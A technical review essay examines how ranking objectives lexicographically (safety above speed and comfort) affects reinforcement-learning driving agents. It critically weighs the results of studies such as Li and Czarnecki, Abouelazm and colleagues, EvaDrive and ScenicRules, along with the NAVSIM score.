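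In a separate test, LPPG-RL trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright, move forward and use little effort, in that order of priority. Ordinary PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, learned from a weighted sum of the same rewards. After seven million steps, LPPG-RL scored 108 for moving forward against PPO's 62, and its effort penalty was 16 against 27. PPO did slightly better on the top objective, scoring 571 for staying upright against LPPG-RL's 543. At 5 points per step, that is about 114 steps against 109, and with only five seeds the difference may be chance. Qiu and colleagues attribute it to LPPG-RL's subproblem exploration, which devotes only part of the training to staying upright.

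Dykstra's algorithm computes the projection quickly when there are few objectives. With one objective, it found a direction in 0.93 milliseconds on average, compared with 18.3 for the fastest general-purpose solver tested. With 20 objectives, it took 22 milliseconds, compared with 87. The advantage nearly disappeared at 50 objectives, and at 100 both took about three seconds. Few robots would need that many ranks, unless engineers gave each traffic rule its own rank.

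### When there are too few samples

Projection protects a higher objective only if the learner has an accurate gradient for that objective, which it must estimate from a limited number of trials. Suppose the true safety gradient is $(1, 0)$ but the estimate is $(1, 0.5)$. The estimate's dot product with the speed gradient $(-1, 2)$ is zero, which indicates no conflict, so the learner follows the speed gradient unchanged. At a step size of 0.1, this reduces safety by about 0.1, the same loss as if safety had no priority.

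These errors can reinforce themselves. Without subproblem exploration, LPPG-RL scored 604 for the second goal and 199 for the first, which reverses the intended order. Qiu and colleagues explain that early trials cover only a small part of the map, so the estimates are biased and some harmful updates look permissible. The robot then spends more time near the lower-ranked goal and collects even less information about the higher-ranked one. Subproblem exploration counters this by regularly training on the higher-ranked objectives alone. It restored the order in these tests, but it can't correct an estimate if the relevant events almost never happen.

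Collisions can be too rare to appear in most training batches. Qiu and colleagues used batches of 2,048 steps. If each sample were instead a complete fast pass with a collision risk of 5 per million, only about 1% of batches would contain a collision. In the other 99%, a learner that received −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and estimated its gradient only from those rewards, would get a safety gradient of exactly zero. Every direction $d$ satisfies $0 \cdot d \ge 0$, so the projection would allow any change that made the car faster.

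Engineers can give the learner more information about safety by adding more frequent penalties, such as one for passing too close to another vehicle, or by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator. With either method, however, the robot's top-ranked objective becomes a substitute for collision risk. If the penalty covers only the distance to other vehicles, the car could keep well clear of them and still pass too fast to stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind one.

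## Measured effects on collisions, violations, comfort and speed

A car may have fewer collisions because it handles traffic better or because it drives more slowly or stops, so researchers have to measure speed or distance as well as collisions. They also have to compare a car that ranks its objectives with one that uses a well-tuned weighted sum of them. Few tests of ranked objectives do both, and most do not measure comfort.

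### Early tests in city traffic

Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car in the traffic simulator SUMO to cross a junction between a major and a minor road. They used the version of thresholded Q-learning that allows slack on each action, with neural networks instead of tables. The car had four objectives, in this order:

1. Make no invalid lane change, such as moving left where there is no left lane.
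2. Avoid collisions. The car lost a point for a collision, and also for being less than three seconds from one while the time was still shrinking.
3. Give way when required, and turn from the correct lane.
4. Drive smoothly and keep up speed.

Hand-written rules handled the first and last objectives, and the car learned the other two. A comparison car learned from a weighted sum of the same rewards. A third car also ranked the objectives, but it learned the danger from each of up to 32 nearby vehicles separately and judged every action by the most dangerous one. After up to 30 hours of training, the researchers ran each car through 1,000 random episodes:

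| Car | Collisions | Failures to give way | Turning violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked, vehicles learned separately | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The drop from 32.9% to 10.9% is the best estimate of ranking's effect, because those two cars used the same kind of network for safety. The further drop to 3.6% came from learning about each vehicle separately. The first drop may still overstate the effect of ranking, because the ranked car used hand-written rules for two objectives, while the other car apparently learned everything from one combined reward.

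Li and Czarnecki tried several weightings for the comparison car and found none that was significantly better. They concede that a good one might exist, but testing each new set of weights means training the car again. Before the final test, they adjusted the ranked cars' slack by hand, which they could do without retraining. This is a practical advantage of slack, but it also means the ranked cars were more finely tuned.

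The study also shows that a collision rate can be misleading. At one point in training, the weighted-sum car seemed to be doing better than the ranked cars, but videos showed that it had learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road and wait until all the traffic had gone. The researchers did not report comfort or speed for the final cars.

Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani (2021), in *Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ranked safety above speed for a car driving among pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator with detailed streets. This car had fewer collisions and a higher average speed than a single-objective car, so it did not become safer by slowing down. But the single-objective car simply learned from the sum of the two rewards, and the test covered only 100 episodes, so few that even a fall from 10 collisions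 to 5 could easily be chance.

### Comparing whole distributions of outcomes

In March 2026, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues reported a more detailed test in *Beyond Scalar Rewards: Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Preordered Objectives for Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving*. (Shakerinava and colleagues' separate paper has the same main title.) In the March test, the car uses a camera and a laser scanner, and chooses a target speed and a position relative to the centre of the lane. A separate planner turns that choice into a path.

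The objectives, in order of priority, are safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Safety means not colliding and not leaving the road, and risk includes keeping clear of other vehicles. The researchers also tested a partial ranking in which risk and lane keeping rank below safety and above progress, but neither ranks above the other.

For each action, this car estimates a range of possible totals for each objective, expressed as quantiles, rather than one average value. Its network builds on the implicit quantile network (IQN), a standard method.

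Suppose that the car is at a junction and can wait, cross slowly or cross fast. These invented figures show four quantiles of each action's total reward for risk, rescaled so that all twelve numbers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Action | Lowest quantile | Second | Third | Highest | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.425 |
| Cross slowly | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.400 |
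| Cross fast | −3.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.750 |

Crossing fast usually gets the car clear of traffic soonest, but its worst outcome is very bad. The method builds an ideal action from the best value in each column, here 0.0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1. An action's shortfall is its average distance below that ideal. One action beats another if its shortfall is smaller by more than a tolerance, $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, waiting and crossing slowly tie, and both beat crossing fast. With $\epsilon$ at 0.4, all three tie.

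Abouelazm and colleagues call this quantile dominance, and say that it keeps information which a single statistic would discard. Their formulas don't bear this out. If $z_k(a)$ is the value of action $a$ at quantile $k$, $z_k^{*}$ is the best value there and $K$ is the number of quantiles, the difference between two shortfalls is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \bigl(z_k^{*} - z_k(b)\bigr) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \bigl(z_k^{*} - z_k(a)\bigr) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k(a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k(b)$$

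Subtracting one action's shortfall from another's cancels the ideal and leaves the difference between their averages. In the table, the averages are 0.1 for waiting, 0.125 for crossing slowly and −0.225 for crossing fast, and they differ by as much as the shortfalls do. An action that always scores 0 would tie with one that scores −3 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. The method therefore gives no more protection against rare disasters than an ordinary average, whereas Li and Sun's ranking of low quantiles would distinguish the two actions.

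The average may still have been a good choice. The researchers also tried conditional value at risk, which is based only on the worst outcomes, and a measure that combines the average with the variance. With the same tolerance, and traffic at half the maximum density, the car collided in 44.8% of runs with conditional value at risk, 33.3% with the combined measure and 21.7% with quantile dominance.

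### Which actions survive

The method considers each objective after those ranked above it. For each objective, it compares only the pairs of actions that are still undecided and drops any action that a surviving action beats. A lower objective can't reverse a result from a higher one, and at least one action always survives. The car then picks at random among the remaining actions.

For a full ranking, this amounts to slack on each action, measured in standard deviations. If the rescaling is redone in each situation, as the description suggests, the same $\epsilon$ allows a larger loss of safety the more the actions differ.

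A partial ranking can leave more actions to choose from, as when a rulebook doesn't rank two rules against each other. If moving left is less risky but staying put is better for lane keeping, neither action eliminates the other, and the car may do either.

The order of the objectives can also affect learning. As in lexicographic value iteration, the car can base its estimates only on later choices that the ranking permits, so an action gets no credit for progress that would require dangerous driving.

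### Results at junctions without traffic lights

They trained every car three times and tested it in CARLA at three junctions that it had never seen. The basic comparison car was an IQN with a weighted sum of the rewards. A second had as many output branches as the ranked car, to check whether a bigger network explained the results. Each cell gives the percentage of runs with a collision, then the percentage in which the car succeeded:

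| Method | Half traffic | Three-quarters | Full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 24.8 / 73.7 | 47.2 / 51.3 | 53.8 / 43.4 |
| Weighted sum, bigger network | 27.2 / 70.4 | 45.1 / 53.2 | 48.5 / 49.8 |
| Full ranking, $\epsilon = 0.4$ | 21.7 / 76.3 | 40.3 / 58.0 | 51.2 / 45.5 |
| Full ranking, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 17.5 / 81.6 | 31.4 / 67.9 | 35.3 / 63.7 |
| Same, but order not used in training | 13.6 / 81.6 | 27.7 / 64.6 | 33.5 / 61.2 |
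| Partial ranking, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 16.1 / 79.7 | 33.7 / 63.0 | 34.3 / 64.2 |

With the tighter tolerance, ranking reduced collisions in full traffic by 18.5 percentage points compared with the basic weighted sum, but the weighted sum's results had a standard deviation of 16.3 points. If we treat the three training runs as the independent results, the difference is about 1.9 standard errors in full traffic and 1.5 in half traffic, which is encouraging but far from conclusive. The ranked car's standard deviation was only 4.5 points in full traffic, and this consistency makes the method easier to rely on.

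Most of the ranked car's advantage in full traffic depends on the tolerance, $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.4, it collided slightly more often than the car using the larger weighted-sum network. The researchers tried two tolerances but took the comparison cars' weights from an earlier paper, whose scheme already gave more weight to higher-ranked objectives. Those weights were reasonable, but a search might have found better ones.

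Abouelazm and colleagues prefer the version trained with the order because it succeeded at least as often. But the version trained without it did better on the order's top objective. With the runs in which the car left the road added, the totals are 18.5%, 31.9% and 36.0% for the version trained with the order, and 15.8%, 30.9% and 34.8% for the version trained without it. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they give no sign that training with the order made the car safer.

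The second version's totals may be lower because more of its runs ran out of time. In 2.6% to 4.5% of its runs, the car did not succeed, collide or leave the road, so it presumably timed out. For the preferred version, that figure was at most about 0.3%.

In full traffic, the preferred version covered 68.8% of its route on average, compared with 55.8% for the basic weighted sum, so it clearly didn't become safer by staying put. That works out at about 0.51 collisions per full route length driven, against 0.96. The researchers did not report speed, so it could still have driven more slowly. They also did not report comfort, one of the five objectives. The only direct measures of rule-following were leaving the road and a lane-keeping score, which improved by 29% to 37%.

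The full and partial rankings did about equally well when the cars used them in training. When they didn't, the partial ranking did much worse, with collisions in 25.0% of runs in half traffic instead of 16.1%. The cars may have had more trouble learning consistent values when the ranking left more choices open, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

### How the NAVSIM score treats safety

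Many driving researchers compare planners with a single score and never state a ranking. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, asks a planner for a trajectory in a recorded real-world situation and simulates the next four seconds. As Jiao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *EvaDrive*, set out the first version of its score, it has the form

$$\text{score} = N \times D \times \frac{w_P P + w_T T + w_C C}{w_P + w_T + w_C}$$

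- $N$ is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0 if it hits another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- $D$ is 1 if the car stays within the area where it may drive, and 0 if any corner leaves it.
- $P$ measures progress from 0 to 1, compared with what a reference planner could safely achieve.
- $T$ is 0 if the car would at any point collide within one second at its present speed and direction, and 1 otherwise.
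- $C$ is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning all stay within comfort limits, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that the three weights are equal and there are two trajectories. The slow one brakes uncomfortably and makes only a tenth of the possible progress, but is otherwise faultless, so it scores $(0.1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.37$. The fast one makes full progress in comfort, and its score depends on what happens on the way:

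| What happens on the fast trajectory | Its score | Slow trajectory | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hits a cyclist | 0 | 0.37 | Slow |
| It hits a static object, with full marks otherwise | 0.50 | 0.37 | Fast |
| It only narrowly misses a cyclist | 0.67 | 0.37 | Fast |

In the first row, the score behaves like a safety-first order, because no amount of progress or comfort can make up for a zero. In the second row, progress outweighs a collision. In the third, a near miss loses a third of the marks, but good progress more than makes up for it. Ranking collisions first and near misses second would select the slow trajectory every time.

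The multiplied terms aren't ranked against each other either. A car that hits a pedestrian scores zero, and so does a car that puts one wheel outside the permitted area to avoid the pedestrian. When every available trajectory breaks one of these rules, a lexicographic order would still rank the least bad one first, but the score may be the same for all of them.

A second version of NAVSIM also multiplies the score by terms for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, and adds lane keeping and a stricter comfort test to the average. The score therefore comes closer to ranking law above comfort, but it still doesn't rank the multiplied terms against each other.

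### EvaDrive: good scores without a fixed order

Jiao and colleagues built EvaDrive, a planner that generates 64 trajectories and estimates how good each is on every objective. It keeps those on the Pareto front, typically eight or nine, and uses some of them to guide a second round of proposals. It doesn't rank the objectives in a fixed order or, at least when comparing candidates, combine them into a single score.

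On the first version of NAVSIM, EvaDrive scored 94.9 out of 100. TrajHF, which learns from human feedback with one combined reward, scored 94.0, and DiffusionDrive scored 88.1. These scores are evidence that a planner can perform well without strictly ranking its objectives, especially because the benchmark heavily penalizes serious safety failures.

EvaDrive's gain is weaker evidence against ranking itself, because none of the competing planners used an explicit ranking. Most of the gain also came from components other than the Pareto front. When the researchers added components one at a time, separate rewards for the objectives added 3.6 points and repeated rounds added another 2.0. Guidance from the Pareto front then raised the score by only 0.5 points, from 93.7 to 94.2. The researchers did not repeat the training runs to measure the usual variation, so this 0.5-point increase may mean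 little.

EvaDrive also still needs weights. A Pareto front contains several trajectories, and the car can drive only one. The researchers train the planner with a weighted sum of the objectives, and change the weights to produce different driving styles:

| Weights | No collisions | Permitted area | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 99.1 | 98.8 | 87.2 | 97.1 | 100 | 93.5 |
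| Balanced | 98.9 | 98.5 | 91.9 | 96.2 | 100 | 94.2 |
| Aggressive | 98.7 | 97.9 | 93.3 | 95.8 | 100 | 94.9 |
| Learned | 89.3 | 90.1 | 76.5 | 88.2 | 91.7 | 87.2 |

The conservative style ranks first when safety has priority, but the aggressive style gets the highest overall score. Switching from the conservative to the aggressive style lowers the collision-avoidance score by only 0.4 points, but this raises the points lost from 0.9 to 1.3, an increase of more than 40%. The car also makes 6.1 points more progress. A team that chose its planner by the overall score would therefore accept more collisions without having decided to. The exact increase is uncertain, because both styles score 98.9 for avoiding collisions in the paper's main results.

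The result in the last row supports people who distrust weighted sums. When the system learned its own weights, it shifted them towards objectives that were easy to improve and neglected safety, which was harder to improve. The researchers went back to setting the weights by hand, which prevented the shift, as a fixed ranking would also have done.

The first version's comfort test is too easy to separate these styles, since every hand-set style got full marks. On the second version's stricter test, EvaDrive's aggressive style scored 55.9, compared with 77.0 for DriveSuprim, a competitor with the same size of image network, and 90.1 for human drivers. EvaDrive still beat DriveSuprim overall, by 86.3 to 83.1, helped by a progress score of 96.6 against 88.4.

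Comfort was also poor on Bench2Drive, a set of tests in CARLA in which the planner's choices affect what happens next. EvaDrive completed 40.5% of routes, more than any competitor, but scored only 18.8 for comfort, compared with 46.0 for VAD, an older system that completed 15% of routes.

### ScenicRules: searching for broken priorities

ScenicRules, which Chang and colleagues released in February 2026, uses an explicit ranking of rules to judge driving systems. Its default order puts safety-critical rules first, followed by road compliance, rules that make traffic safer and smoother, rules that make the car predictable to others, precautions against possible future dangers, and finally progress and comfort.

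The benchmark describes each situation in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes. A program might specify that the car goes straight while an oncoming vehicle turns left, and give ranges for their speeds instead of exact values. One program can therefore produce many different simulations.

With two other vehicles and a pedestrian, there are 3,232 possible combinations of manoeuvres and positions. Chang and colleagues picked 100 of them by repeatedly adding the one that differed most from those already chosen. Each combination has seven features, and every combination they left out differs from at least one chosen combination in no more than two features. They used the same method to pick another 100 situations without a pedestrian.

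The researchers added 27 near-accidents based on collision reports that companies filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. A language model turned a one-paragraph summary of each report into a Scenic program, which the researchers corrected where necessary.

For each situation, a search program ran 30 simulations and used the earlier results to choose speeds and distances that were more likely to cause a failure. The researchers tested two systems in the MetaDrive simulator. One was a rule-based planner that follows a given path, and the other was a policy trained with PPO. Each cell gives the percentage of simulations in which the system broke at least one rule, then its average violation score:

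| Situations | Rule-based planner | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% / 0.127 | 96.9% / 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians | 86.4% / 0.124 | 97.7% / 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% / 0.470 | 96.5% / 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | 98.0% / 0.265 | 92.7% / 0.105 |

The rule-based planner did slightly better in common situations and much worse in near-accidents. This may be because it keeps to its path even when an emergency requires leaving it. The percentages come from a search for failures, so they don't describe ordinary driving. They also include breaches of any rule, even one about comfort.

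The systems also failed differently in the same kind of situation. When an oncoming vehicle turned left across the junction, the car under test in one simulation hit it after failing to yield. In another, the car avoided the collision by swerving out of the drivable area. Ranking the rules shows that the second failure is less serious, while a simple count would treat the two as equal because each broke three rules.

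Like Veer and colleagues' reward, the violation score doubles the points with each step up the ranking, but it gives points for breaking rules rather than following them. With four strictly ranked rules, the points are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the researchers divide the total by the maximum, 15. The score preserves the ranking within a single run, but not when averaged over many runs. A car that breaks the top rule in a quarter of its runs averages $\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{8}{15} = 0.13$, and so does a car that breaks only the third rule, but in every run. If the top rule is about hitting people, those two cars are not equally good. Chang and colleagues don't give separate results for collisions, comfort or speed, so readers can't tell from the averages which kind of car they tested.

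Neither system was built to follow the ranking, so these results don't measure how ranking affects behaviour. The benchmark would be more informative if researchers ran a ranked planner and a well-tuned weighted sum through the same 227 situations.

### Fair weights and equal speed

Suppose a car with ranked objectives collides on 2% of trips at an average of 20 km/h, while a car using a weighted sum collides on 3% at 30 km/h. The ranking may have reduced collisions, or the lower speed may have. To find out, researchers could raise the safety weight until the weighted-sum car also averages 20 km/h. If it then collides on 1.8% of trips, the ranking had no safety advantage at that speed. They would need to repeat this at several speeds and give both methods the same number of tuning attempts.

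None of these driving studies reports a comparison like that. Li and Czarnecki came closest on weights, because they tried several, and Deshpande and colleagues came closest on speed. The comparison for the tiered-penalty controller, described in the previous section on real-time planning, was cleaner in one respect because the researchers changed only the weights. But that controller used penalties rather than a strict order.

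The evidence that ranking reduces collisions in simulation is moderately good, since three separate studies found a reduction. I doubt the reduction would be as large after a thorough search for weights. A large enough weight can reproduce a strict order in a fixed, known problem, so part of the measured reduction probably reflects the difficulty of finding good weights, which still matters to an engineer who has to find them.

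These numbers are also hard to apply to real roads. Abouelazm and colleagues' preferred car collided in 17.5% of its runs even in the lightest traffic tested, nearly 90,000 times the risk of the slow pass in the worked case. Ranking may prevent many of the crude mistakes that cause such collisions but do little about the rare mistakes a competent car still makes.

None of these studies tested a ranked planner in a real car on the road. NAVSIM uses recordings of real traffic, but the planner's choices can't affect what the other drivers do. The contextual planner did run on a small indoor robot, at much lower speeds and with much less at stake.

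Chang and colleagues describe videos of two incidents involving real cars. In Austin, a Waymo swerved into the next lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it, and elsewhere a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the first as putting collision avoidance above lane keeping, and the second as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. A weighted sum could have produced either manoeuvre, so the videos can't show whether the software ranked its objectives.
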